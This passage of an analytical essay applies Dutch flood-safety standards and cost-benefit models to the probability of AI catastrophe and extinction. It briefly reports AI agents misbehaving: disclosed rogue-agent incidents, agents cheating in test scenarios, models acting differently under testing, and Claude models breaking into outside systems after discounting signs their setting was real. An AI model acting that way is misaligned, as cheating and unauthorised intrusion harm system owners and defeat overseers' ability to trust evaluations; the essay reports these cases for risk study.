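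AI developers have no comparable theory. Wisakanto and colleagues explain that engineers assess a power grid by combining the failure rates of its generators, lines and transformers, but a neural network does not divide into parts with known failure rates. Its behaviour can also change after further training. Developers fit billions of internal values to data without designing what each one does, so a test in one setting gives little guidance about how the network will behave in another. Unlike a dike, a network may also behave differently while it is being tested.

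Dutch engineers have also had to revise many flood probabilities, and their standard model of piping (erosion under a dike caused by seeping water) is incomplete. But they can usually trace an error to something measurable, such as the soil. When an AI test turns out to be misleading, developers may not know which of their other tests have the same flaw.

### Incidents as frequency data

By mid-October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks with some independence. These cases happened in real work, so they are direct evidence that some failures are possible.

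The 19 cases do not give a failure rate without the number of tasks the agents carried out. The rate would be about 1 in 530,000 if they carried out 10 million tasks over the same period, and 1 in 53 million if they carried out a billion. The company also chose which cases to publish, and nobody knows how many it missed. Ziosi and colleagues point out that the main public databases of AI incidents depend on voluntary reports and use incompatible formats. Aviation has reporting systems too, but it also records flight-hours, so analysts can calculate the number of incidents per flight-hour.

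In tests, the total number of runs is known, so the frequency of a behavior can be calculated. In its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (2026), the security company Gray Swan reports how often AI agents cheated in 25 scenarios. The rates ranged from 0.8% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, which is good evidence that models differ greatly.

To get from a 0.8% cheating rate to a yearly probability of catastrophe, someone would have to estimate how often an agent has the opportunity to do serious damage, how often it would take that opportunity, and how often people or other safeguards would stop it. Each of those probabilities may be very different from the rate of cheating in a test. Copies of a model also share the same flaws, so even if the average failure rate is low, many copies may fail at once when circumstances change.

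Analysts can still use incidents to correct a risk model's assumptions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into outside systems. Testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. The models discounted signs that their surroundings were real. An analyst who had assumed that a model would be more careful outside a test should now raise the estimate for that step, though four cases are too few to determine by how much.

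### Forecasts of biological risk

There are few incidents to count, so estimates of AI-enabled biological risk depend mostly on judgement. In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 forecasters with strong track records. The median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people at 0.3%, or about 1 in 330. The estimate rose to 1.5%, or about 1 in 67, if AI could match a team of leading virologists on a test of practical laboratory problems.

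Most of the experts expected AI to reach that level only after 2030, but a test commissioned by the institute showed that a model had already reached it in 2025. The higher estimate therefore already applied, although the experts did not know it. They thought that safeguards on AI models and compulsory screening of synthetic DNA orders would together bring the risk back down to 0.4%.

A test score may overstate what people can do with a model's help. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices in a real laboratory to work with either AI models from mid-2025 or only the internet. About 5% of the AI group and 7% of the internet group completed the core set of tasks, a difference that was not statistically significant.

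This trial is better evidence than a forecast because people attempted the work. But so few people finished in either group that it could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues pooled results across the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. So AI may have done nothing for these novices or more than doubled their success. The trial also did not include experienced scientists or the stronger models of 2026. It is a reason to lower the estimate for novices using older models, but much less reason to change it for other groups.

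### How far experts disagree about extinction

Estimates of the worst outcome vary even more. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger, Rosenberg et al., 2023) describes a 2022 forecasting tournament in which participants estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median was 3% among AI specialists and 0.38% among "superforecasters", people with outstanding records on shorter-term questions. Months of discussion, with rewards for persuasive arguments, did little to bring the two groups' estimates closer.

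Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). One question concerned the chance that AI causes extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, within 100 years. The median answer was 5% and the mean was 14.4%. The table converts these figures into yearly probabilities, assuming the risk is the same every year.

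| Estimate | Over the whole period | Equivalent per year |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, median | 0.38% by 2100 | 1 in 20,000 |
| AI specialists in the tournament, median | 3% by 2100 | 1 in 2,600 |
| AI researchers, median | 5% in 100 years | 1 in 1,900 |
| AI researchers, mean | 14.4% in 100 years | 1 in 640 |

Even the lowest figure is above the Grebbedijk's limit, although a flood in the Gelderse Vallei would be far less severe than human extinction. The figures assume a constant yearly risk, which is doubtful. If the specialists' entire 3% risk fell within one decade, the yearly risk in that decade would be about 1 in 330.

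These numbers are less reliable than the flood probabilities they resemble. The researchers' answers depended on how the question was worded. When it covered only extinction or loss of power caused by people failing to control AI, the median rose from 5% to 10%, although one cause cannot be more likely to produce these outcomes than all AI-related causes together. Different people answered the two versions, but random differences between the groups are unlikely to explain a doubling.

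The tournament's forecasters also underestimated the speed of AI progress. The superforecasters expected AI to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the specialists expected it in 2030, but it happened in 2025. This shows that a good forecasting record in other fields is a weak guide to accuracy on AI. Their estimates of extinction are not necessarily too low, though, since faster progress might also help people make AI safe.

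### Structured expert judgement

Dutch flood researchers also consult experts when they lack data, but they can check how reliable those experts are. In structured expert judgement, each expert answers questions privately, gives a range as well as a best guess, and explains the reasons. The version that Roger Cooke developed at Delft adds questions whose answers the analysts already know. If an expert gives ranges that should contain the true value 90% of the time, the analysts can count how often they do. The analysts then give more weight to experts whose ranges are reliable and narrow.

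Rongen, Morales-Nápoles and Kok applied this method to the Meuse in *Using the classical model for structured expert judgment to estimate extremes* (2024). Existing models had not predicted the river's severe flood of July 2021. Seven experts estimated the flow in its tributaries during fairly common floods, which could be checked against measurements, and during extreme ones, which could not. The method gave most of the weight to the two experts who had done best on the common floods. Combining the experts' estimates with measurements gave the most plausible results, since measurements alone provided little information about extreme floods and the estimates alone were of little use for ordinary ones. Such estimates can help determine how much water a dike must withstand.

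Murray and colleagues used a related procedure but gave every expert equal weight and did not test them on questions with known answers. They did check whether experts whose estimates were far from the group's average gave wider ranges, as a reasonable person might. The correlation between distance and width varied from 0.08 to 0.8, so some experts hardly adjusted their confidence at all. Because the check compares experts only with each other, it cannot show whether the whole group is wrong.

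AI forecasters could answer test questions too, for instance about next year's ransomware payments or the next model's laboratory skills. Their answers would show which of them are overconfident. This would work best for cybercrime, where large attacks resemble small ones, just as an extreme flood on the Meuse is a larger version of a common one. A permanent loss of control over AI may have little in common with anything forecasters can practise on.

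### Whether the outcomes can be listed

All these methods assume that someone has listed the main ways things could go wrong. In *Dark Speculation* (2025), Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues dispute this assumption. A drug regulator may not know how often a new drug damages the liver, but doctors know what liver damage is and how to recognise it. Frontier AI could cause harms that no one has thought of. A probability distribution needs a set of possible outcomes, and if that set is unknown, the probabilities lose much of their meaning. People also tend to treat the worst event they have seen as the worst that can happen, as dike builders did when they built slightly above the level of the last flood.

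Carpenter and colleagues still think estimates can be useful. They want one group to invent detailed catastrophes and a separate group of insurance underwriters to estimate their likelihood and cost, repeating the process so that more of the unknown outcomes become known. The US government already asks insurers to do something similar for terrorism. In 2024 it described a car bomb spreading radioactive caesium over Atlanta, specified the street corner and wind speed, and asked insurers to estimate their losses. Carpenter and colleagues think such detail can also reduce excessive fear, because a vague disaster may seem less likely once someone has to explain how it would happen.

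Murray and colleagues also argue for publishing uncertain numbers because experts can then see exactly where they disagree. If one expert expects 10 criminal groups and another 40, they can look for evidence about the number of groups. Ziosi and colleagues caution that a number can also hide uncertainty and suggest more precision than the evidence supports, especially when officials compare very different risks.

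Rough numbers are more useful for comparing risks than for checking a total against a legal limit. An error in the number of ransomware groups affects the estimates with and without AI alike, so it largely cancels out when analysts estimate the proportional increase in risk from AI or which safeguard reduces the risk most, but it still distorts the total. Kind's study of the dikes had the same weakness, since its ranking of areas was more reliable than the exact standard for any of them.

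A regulator can reject a model without a complete list of catastrophe scenarios, because if the combined probability of the known ones exceeds the limit, finding more can only increase the excess. Approving a model is harder, because a scenario nobody has thought of may make it too dangerous even if the known ones stay below the limit. Dutch engineers allow for this by reserving 30% of a dike's permitted flood probability for causes other than the main ones, and they have centuries of breaches as evidence that the reserve is large enough. An AI regulator could also reserve a share, but would have almost no evidence for choosing 30% over 90%.

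## Cost-benefit analysis of an AI risk limit

A regulator with a reliable estimate of the yearly probability of an AI catastrophe would still have to decide how low that probability should be. For most Dutch dikes, that decision started from van Dantzig's rule, which balances the cost of extra safety against the damage it prevents. The rule works for any risk that falls steadily as spending on safety rises, so it can be tried on AI, although every input is harder to estimate than for floods.

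### The dike formula with AI inputs

Let C be the cost of dividing the yearly probability of a catastrophe by e (about 2.7), and let V be the loss if the catastrophe happens. For the dikes of central Holland, C was about 16 million guilders. With a discount rate of δ, van Dantzig's optimal probability is

P* = δC/V

At this point a year's interest on C equals the expected yearly loss, PV, so further spending no longer pays.

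The figures in the table are assumptions, not estimates. The discount rate is 3%, and each death counts as a loss of $10 million. The lower cost might cover research and security. The higher cost also includes the value lost when safety work delays a model and its benefits arrive later.

| Cost of dividing the probability by e | One million deaths | Eight billion deaths |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 3 in 100,000 per year | 4 in a billion per year |
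| $1 trillion | 3 in 1,000 per year | 4 in 10 million per year |

The first result happens to be close to the Grebbedijk's limit of 1 in 30,000. The weakest and strictest results differ by a factor of 800,000, because the costs differ by a factor of 100 and the losses by a factor of 8,000.

The costs differ much less than the probabilities. Going from the limit for a million deaths to the limit for eight billion means dividing the probability by e nine more times, which costs $90 billion in the top row and $9 trillion in the bottom one. If safety is cheap, people who disagree widely about the stakes can still agree on roughly what to spend.

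### What a catastrophe would cost

Eight billion deaths at $10 million each come to $80 quadrillion, more than 160 times the world's total wealth. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) values extinction at only $487 trillion to $600 trillion. The lower figure is the world's total wealth, and the higher one comes from the legal scholar Richard Posner. At the midpoint of that range, the optimal probabilities of extinction are about 150 times higher, at 6 in 10 million and 6 in 100,000.

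The larger valuation, $80 quadrillion, fits better with how governments value safety. It implies that lowering the risk of extinction by one in a million is worth $80 billion, and nobody would ever have to pay the full sum. Total wealth comes to about $61,000 per person and measures property, which would have no owners after extinction. But the $10 million value per life is an American figure. People in poorer countries can afford to pay less for safety, and using a world average of $1 million would make every limit ten times weaker.

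Extinction also differs from a flood because it can happen only once. Van Dantzig added up the expected damage of floods year after year, which gives PV/δ. For an event that cannot recur, the sum is PV/(δ + P), as if the yearly risk were part of the discount rate. At a yearly risk of 4 in 10 million the two sums are almost the same, but at 3% the second is half the first. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) finds that the risk of extinction also makes people more impatient, and so less willing to invest in preventing it. After an extinction, nobody could correct the standard the way the Dutch did after 1953.

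These sums count only people alive now. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones also counts one future population the size of today's and values each of its lives twice as highly. That triples V and makes the limit three times stricter. Counting the trillions of people who might live in the distant future would push the limit close to zero and justify almost any sacrifice to meet it. In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley see this as a reason why democratic governments cannot base policy on the distant future. They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies spending much more on preventing catastrophes.

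V is also hard to estimate because catastrophes come in many sizes. Suppose each tenfold increase in the number of deaths makes an AI disaster only five times rarer. Each tenfold step then contributes twice as many expected deaths as the one before, so most of the expected loss comes from the largest disasters, for which there are no data. Statisticians call such a distribution fat-tailed. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argued that fat tails can matter more than the choice of discount rate. His "dismal theorem" describes conditions under which the expected loss has no upper limit, so cost-benefit analysis no longer works.

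Nordhaus (2010) replied that the theorem holds only under limited conditions on the uncertainty and people's risk aversion. The number of deaths from AI cannot exceed the population, so the expected loss is finite as long as extinction is assigned a finite value. The cost-benefit calculation is then possible, but its result depends heavily on that value.

A limit for AI depends partly on what governments do about other possible catastrophes. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) shows that a society facing several catastrophes should not necessarily avert all of them, even if the benefit of averting each one on its own exceeds the cost. Each programme leaves people poorer, which makes the next one harder to afford. The benefit of averting one catastrophe also depends on whether the others are averted. If AI and nuclear war each had an independent 50% chance of ending civilisation,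 removing one risk would raise the chance of survival from 25% to 50%, and then removing the other would raise it to 100%.

### What safety costs

Engineers know roughly how much it costs to raise a dike by another metre and how much less often the sea will reach the new height. There are no comparable estimates for AI. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) points out that nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the danger.

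Gan instead builds a scenario from the judgements of the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes forecasts about AI. In this scenario, the chance of catastrophe is 75% if a leading company develops AI at full speed for 18 months. As in van Dantzig's model, each further step in safety divides the risk by the same factor. If the company used all its computing power for safety research, the risk would halve every 2.9 months. The final model's risk would have to fall by a factor of 57 to stay under a ceiling of roughly 1% a month, which would take about 17 months. If the research were half as productive, it would take 34 months, but Gan allows only 30 months in total before a rival might overtake the company.

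A second paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), allows a rough estimate of the cost of safety in the same scenario. Moving computing power from customers to safety research, mostly early on, lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, and customers lose about two months' worth of services. The shift roughly halves the underlying hazard, so dividing the hazard by e would mean giving up a little over three months of services. Assuming those services are worth $10 billion a month, C would be about $32 billion. But getting from 51% to 1 in 10,000 would require dividing the hazard by e about nine more times, and nobody knows whether the ninth division would cost the same as the first.

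Safety measures may also wear out faster than dikes. The formula assumes that paying C once lowers the probability for good. If new models make old safeguards useless and developers have to pay C again every year, the yearly cost is all of C, not just the interest on it. With C at $10 billion, the optimal probability of an event that kills a million people rises from 3 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000.

The largest cost may be delay. People can keep living and working behind a dike while a water board strengthens it, but a model held back for safety work benefits no one outside the company. If the model would add $500 billion a year to the economy, a two-year delay would cost $1 trillion. Gan finds that the cost depends on where the resources for safety come from. Taking computing power from customers leaves the development schedule unchanged, while taking it from research on more capable models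 delays their benefits.

A company deciding alone would accept a much higher risk. Suppose it is worth $1 trillion and would lose all of that in a catastrophe. With C at $10 billion, the company's optimal probability of catastrophe is 3 in 10,000 per year, while the optimum for everyone who might die in an extinction is 4 in a billion. This would be rational for the company because most of the loss falls on people who do not own it. Jones considers the present outcome almost certainly inefficient for this reason, and raises the possibility of taxing AI chips to pay for safety research.

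### How much risk faster growth could justify

*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) asks how large a risk of extinction is worth accepting for much faster economic growth. In its first model, AI raises growth to 10% a year but carries a yearly risk of killing everyone. Using AI is worthwhile as long as the growth rate divided by the yearly risk exceeds the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. That value is about 6 in the United States, where a year of life is worth about $250,000 and a person consumes about $40,000 a year. At a yearly risk of 1%, the ratio is 10 and people should use AI, but at 2% it falls to 5 and they should stop at once.

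Even at a risk of 1% a year, they should stop eventually, because richer people have more to lose by dying. How soon depends on how quickly the benefit of extra consumption shrinks as people get richer. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being (log utility), they should continue for 40 years and accept a total risk of about 1 in 3. If each doubling adds only half as much as the one before (a risk-aversion coefficient of 2), they should stop after 4.5 years, at a total risk of 4%.

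In Jones's second model, the risk occurs only once, when people adopt AI. The table gives the highest risk at which adopting AI is better than never adopting it.

| Risk-aversion coefficient | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Unlimited consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost log utility) | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

With a risk-aversion coefficient of 2 or 3, even unlimited wealth justifies little risk, because well-being has a ceiling and people in rich countries are already fairly close to it. Longer lives justify much more risk, because people would be trading a chance of early death for a lower chance of death later. If AI cut the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, life expectancy would double from 100 to 200 years.

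Lowering the discount rate, which gives the future more weight, can make the limit stricter or looser. When Jones lowered it in the case of unlimited consumption, the acceptable risk with a coefficient of 2 fell from 7.1% to 3.1%. But if AI also halved the death rate, the acceptable risk rose from about 30% to 91%, because the longer lives of future people then counted for more.

Jones lists two important omissions from the model. It does not include safety work or delay as ways to reduce the risk, and it counts a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, adds some economic growth without AI and the option of pausing for safety work, and finds that both weaken the case for accepting high risks.

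These percentages are unsuitable as legal limits because they don't account for safety work. They are break-even points for a choice between taking the whole risk and giving up AI forever. A family might reasonably prefer a fertile polder with a 1 in 100 yearly chance of flooding to having no land at all, but 1 in 100 would still be the wrong standard if a few more truckloads of clay on the dike could reduce the chance to 1 in 1,000.

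### How much to spend on reducing it

Jones (2025) assumes that people will develop AI and asks how much they should spend to make it safer. A comparison with Covid-19 prompted the paper. The disease had a mortality rate of about 0.3%, and the United States gave up about 4% of its GDP in response. At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than US GDP per person of about $85,000 a year.

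In the baseline, Jones assumes that the risk of extinction over the next decade is 1%, that safety spending can remove at most half of it, and that spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. Jones concludes that the country should spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years. Across 10 million simulations with different inputs, the best amount averages 8.1% of GDP a year, although it is zero in a third of them.

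These results are hard to reconcile with the model's inputs. Spending a year's GDP would cost $85,000 per person and lower the risk by a quarter of a percentage point, which is worth only $25,000 per person if a life is valued at $10 million. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost about $134,000 per person, for a benefit of about $33,000. The model appears to compare ten years of risk reduction with one year of spending, and the simulations use the same equation.

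Large sums can still be justified if the risk is higher or safety is cheaper. When people face a risk once instead of every year, van Dantzig's rule no longer depends on the discount rate, and spending should stop when the remaining risk equals C/V. With Jones's assumptions about effectiveness, C is about $123,000 per person, so spending is worthwhile only while the removable risk is above 1.2%. The removable risk is 0.5% in the baseline, but if the total risk were 5% and half of it were removable, spending about 10% of GDP a year for a decade would be worthwhile. The case for a large budget therefore depends on how effective the spending is, which Jones had to assume.

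### The cost of waiting

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has made the strongest case for accepting a high risk. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) considers only people alive today, who have about 40 years left on average. Bostrom assumes that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, could cure ageing and give them 1,400 years. Launching it immediately would then raise life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%, since a 3% chance of living 1,400 years gives a life expectancy of about 40 years. If it added only 20 years to people's lives, the cutoff would be 33%.

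Like Jones's cutoffs, 97% is a break-even point for an all-or-nothing choice. Bostrom goes on to ask how long people should wait if safety research keeps reducing the risk. They should launch when another year of research would save no more lives than ordinary causes of death would take in that year. The risk at that moment is

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

where m₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40), m₁ is the rate after a successful one (1/1,400), and r measures how quickly the risk falls. The table applies this to a risk that starts at 50%.

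| Yearly fall in the risk | Best time to wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 50% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3.4% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1.0% |

Waiting is not worthwhile if safety research achieves almost nothing, and only a short wait is needed if it achieves a lot. Discounting future years at 3% lowers the 19% to 15%. Bostrom suspects that safety research will be most productive once developers have the finished system to study. He therefore favours moving quickly until that point and then pausing for a few months or years. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021), which presents an earlier and simpler model, found that accepting a risk of a few percent could be rational for humanity, and that selfish decision-makers would accept more.

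Bostrom's death rate of 1/40 a year overstates how many people would die during a short wait. At that rate, 200 million of the world's eight billion people would die each year, but Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year. The actual rate is lower because most people alive now will die decades from now. Using it lowers the risk at launch in the third row from 3.4% to about 1.0%.

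Critics object more to what the model leaves out. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström complains that the model ignores future generations, including the wish of people alive today for humanity to continue. He also doubts that ordinary people would accept even a 1% chance of being killed by AI in return for living to 1,000, and thinks a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone takes such a risk. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one critic said the calculation had "close to zero relevance for policy". The reply was that the interests of existing people can be one part of a broader moral view, and that knowing what that part implies is useful.

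It is reasonable to argue that waiting also imposes a risk on people who have not agreed to it, since the old, the sick and the poor have most to gain from an early launch of superintelligence. But the benefits are as speculative as the danger. If medicine could slow ageing without superintelligence, far fewer people would die during the wait, and Bostrom accepts that a much longer delay could then be best. He does not present his results as policy recommendations.

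A launch is also irreversible. Prins and colleagues cite research showing that it can be better to postpone an irreversible investment if more information will arrive later. Similarly, in Bostrom's model with safety tests, the decision-maker launches early if the system keeps passing and waits if it keeps failing. Bostrom writes that allowing a launch only once a system met a safety standard might be better in theory than a ban, but that the criteria would be hard to specify precisely enough. He also warns that a badly designed pause could move the work to less careful developers or turn into a permanent ban.

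### Paying in money and paying in time

The dike formula can justify either very strict limits or substantial risk, depending on the cost of safety. If the world can divide a one-time risk of extinction by e for $10 billion, it should keep doing so until the risk is about 1 in 8 million. If it can reduce the risk only by waiting, each year of delay loses 62 million lives that a successful AI might have saved, or $620 trillion at $10 million each. If the risk halves every year, dividing it by e takes 1.44 years and costs about $890 trillion, so C/V is 1.1%. Bostrom's method gives 1.0% with actual death rates, slightly less because it allows for the deaths that would still occur after a successful launch.

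Putting a higher value on life makes the first limit stricter but leaves the second unchanged, because waiting both loses and saves lives. The second limit depends on how fast waiting makes AI safer and how many deaths AI would prevent. If AI would prevent only a tenth as many deaths as assumed, waiting would lose a tenth as many lives, and the best risk at launch would fall to about 0.1%.

Developers should therefore take safety measures that cost money but cause little delay, such as better protection against theft of the model, even when the probability of disaster is already very low and however large the benefits of AI turn out to be. A long delay is harder to justify and requires evidence that the extra time will make AI safer. A single legal limit on the probability of disaster would treat both kinds of measure alike. If legislators set the limit low enough to require the inexpensive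 safeguards, they could end up requiring years of delay as well, but a limit high enough to avoid that delay could let developers skip the safeguards.

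## Limits on deaths applied to AI

Cost-benefit analysis can justify a risk of extinction anywhere from less than one in a million to several percent, depending on the cost of safety and the value of AI. Besides using cost-benefit analysis, Dutch law limits each resident's yearly chance of dying to 1 in 100,000 from floods and 1 in 1,000,000 from a hazardous plant.

### The same protection for each person

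To find the highest acceptable probability of a flood, engineers divide the individual limit by the share of residents who would die, after allowing for evacuation. Extinction would kill everyone, with no chance of evacuation, so that share is 1. The highest acceptable probability of extinction is therefore 1 in 100,000 per year under the flood limit and 1 in 1,000,000 per year under the plant limit. The plant limit applies to each activity separately, so ten AI companies that each just met it would together just meet the flood limit.

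The acceptable probability could be higher for smaller catastrophes, because each person would be more likely to survive them. The table assumes that everyone in the world faces the same risk.

| Deaths | Flood limit, per year | Plant limit, per year |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion (everyone) | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 800 million | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 80 million | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
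| 1 million | 1 in 12.5 | 1 in 125 |

The flood limit would allow AI to kill a million people every 12 or 13 years. Dutch engineers would allow somewhat fewer deaths, because they set the standard by the most dangerous neighbourhood and attackers might prefer large cities. But a limit on each person's risk gives little protection against a disaster whose victims are spread across the world.

Some people who work on AI put the risk of extinction far above these limits. According to Axios' *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario*, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that AI could kill all humans and gave his personal estimate of the risk as ">10% within the next decade". A 10% risk over ten years is about 1% a year, which is a thousand times the flood limit and ten thousand times the plant limit. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks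 containment* (2026) lists similar estimates from the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton (10–20%) and Elon Musk (up to 20%), but gives no period for either, so these cannot be compared with a yearly limit.

In November, Paul Christiano, a board member of the OpenAI Foundation, saw a "maybe 20 percent" chance that misaligned AI would stop people from living normally within a year (Wilkins, 2026, *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be "Dead or Enslaved" in One Year*). That is 20,000 times the Dutch limit on a person's yearly chance of dying in a flood, although his estimate includes outcomes in which people survive.

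These comparisons show a gap between some insiders' stated beliefs and the Dutch flood standard, but they don't show that those beliefs are right. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) cites estimates of existential catastrophe ranging from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's 99% to the AI researcher Yann LeCun's effectively zero. The survey found that the experts who knew least about AI safety were also the least worried. Ignorance may explain their lack of concern, but people who already worry about AI are also more likely to study its dangers.

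Still, the total risk between now and 2100 would have to be below about 0.07% to satisfy the flood limit. Even the superforecasters' median estimate, equivalent to about 1 in 20,000 per year, is five times the limit.

### Extending the FN line to eight billion deaths

The guide value that the Netherlands long used for hazardous plants allowed a yearly probability of 0.001/N² for an accident with N or more deaths. For the world's population, this gives

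0.001 / (8 × 10⁹)² ≈ 1.6 × 10⁻²³

That is one extinction in about 6 × 10²² years, or more than four trillion times the age of the universe.

No test could confirm a risk this low, and no calculation could either, because the calculation might be wrong. Suppose engineers had a safety proof of a kind that contained a serious mistake only once in a million proofs. If a mistake meant a yearly risk of 1 in a million, the overall risk would be 1 in a trillion, more than 60 billion times the limit. Natural risks also exceed the limit. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003) puts the yearly chance of an impact by a 10-kilometre asteroid, which could plausibly wipe out humanity, at about 1 in 100 million.

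The number is absurd because officials designed the FN line for accidents at industrial sites. The frequency it permits falls a hundredfold with every tenfold increase in deaths, and there are almost seven such increases between 1,000 and eight billion. Van Dantzig also extended a line far beyond his data, but his line described storms, so later measurements could in principle prove it wrong. The slope of an FN line instead expresses a judgment about how much worse large accidents are, and officials did not make that judgment about extinction when they set rules for sites such as filling stations.

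A gentler slope or a cap changes the result greatly. The second row below starts from the same limit for ten deaths but requires an accident with ten times as many deaths to be only ten times rarer. The third row follows the Dutch line up to 1,000 deaths and then stops tightening.

| Rule | 1,000 deaths | 1 million deaths | 8 billion deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch guide value | 1 in a billion | 1 in 10¹⁵ | 1 in 6 × 10²² |
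| Gentler slope | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 80 trillion |
| Cap at 1,000 deaths | 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion |

With a cap, the limit for extinction depends entirely on where the cap is set. A cap at 100 deaths would give a limit of 1 in 10 million, and one at 10,000 deaths would give 1 in 100 billion. Whoever sets the cap is therefore choosing that limit, and might as well do so openly.

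Kent used something like the gentler slope to judge a physics experiment. Some people feared that the RHIC particle collider in New York might create a form of matter that would consume the Earth. One group of physicists calculated that the chance was below 2 in 100 million over the collider's ten years and called this bound "safe and stringent". Kent multiplied it by the six billion people then alive and got 120 expected deaths. He argued that nobody would have authorised an experiment certain to kill 120 people.

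Kent derived a stricter standard from British rules for radioactive waste, which in his reading cap the risk of killing about five people at 1 in a million per year. Allowing the same expected number of deaths from an event that would kill six billion people gives a limit of about 10⁻¹⁵ per year, and Kent wanted the risk to be far below that. Counting the people who might live over the next billion years lowers the limit to 10⁻²².

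The comparison with certain deaths is more persuasive than the extrapolation, but it does not always favour caution. An extinction risk of 1 in 100,000 per year corresponds to 80,000 expected deaths a year, yet countries permit road traffic, which kills more than a million people a year. Kent's argument worked for a collider partly because its benefits were modest, and he accepts that some cost-benefit analyses might justify a looser limit than 10⁻¹⁵. The physicists also had evidence that AI developers lack, because cosmic rays have been causing similar collisions on the Moon for 4.5 billion years without destroying it.

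### Limits that people have proposed

The best-known figure comes from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and co-author of a standard AI textbook. PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI* quotes his testimony of December 2025 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Russell said that the risk of extinction people would accept as reasonable was "closer to 1 in 100 million per year". He reasoned that AI should be no more dangerous than background risks such as asteroids. His figure matches the asteroid estimate Kent used and is one millionth of Hubinger's 1% a year.

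Russell has also argued from nuclear power. *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (2025) quotes him as saying that if a 1 in 10 million yearly chance of a meltdown is acceptable, the figure for extinction must be between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a billion. This version is weaker, partly because reports of his starting figure differ (The New World gives 1 in a million) and actual limits are looser than either figure. They are 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year in the United States and, according to Behrens and Özcan, 1 in 100,000 in France. Making the American limit ten to a hundred times stricter, as Russell does with his own figure, gives 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million, exactly the range between the two Dutch limits. It is also unclear why extinction should be only ten to a hundred times less acceptable than a meltdown.

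The asteroid argument has a more stable starting point, but people tolerate asteroids because they have little choice. That is no reason to accept a second risk of the same size. The benchmark also depends on which dangers count as background. If nuclear war counted, AI could be much more dangerous and still pass. NDTV reports that Russell wants governments to set acceptable levels "for each type of consequence" rather than a single number, which would look more like an FN curve.

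*A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, an essay by a former ExxonMobil risk assessor, compares AI with industrial practice. It was written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that opposes building superintelligence. In well-run American oil and gas companies, the highest routinely accepted risk from a single source is roughly a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of one death. NASA accepts a 1 in 270 chance per mission of killing the crew, but astronauts know the danger and volunteer. Structural codes can be stricter than the oil industry. For example, the American bridge code aims for a chance of failure of about 1 in 4,300 over a 75-year life, or 1 in 320,000 per year. The essay compares industrial practice with a median survey estimate of a 5–10% chance of human extinction from AI, and concludes that a mature industry facing that risk would halt operations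 at once.

Its benchmark for extinction is 3 in a million. The physicist Arthur Compton reportedly said he would have stopped work on the atomic bomb if the chance of igniting the atmosphere had been higher than that. Kent shows that the figure has little support. The wartime analysis ruled out ignition on physical grounds and gave no probability. Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem, thought Compton had made the number up "off the top of his head" and called it "far, far too large" as an estimate of the risk. The figure is some evidence of what one scientist was willing to risk in wartime, but a poor basis for a standard.

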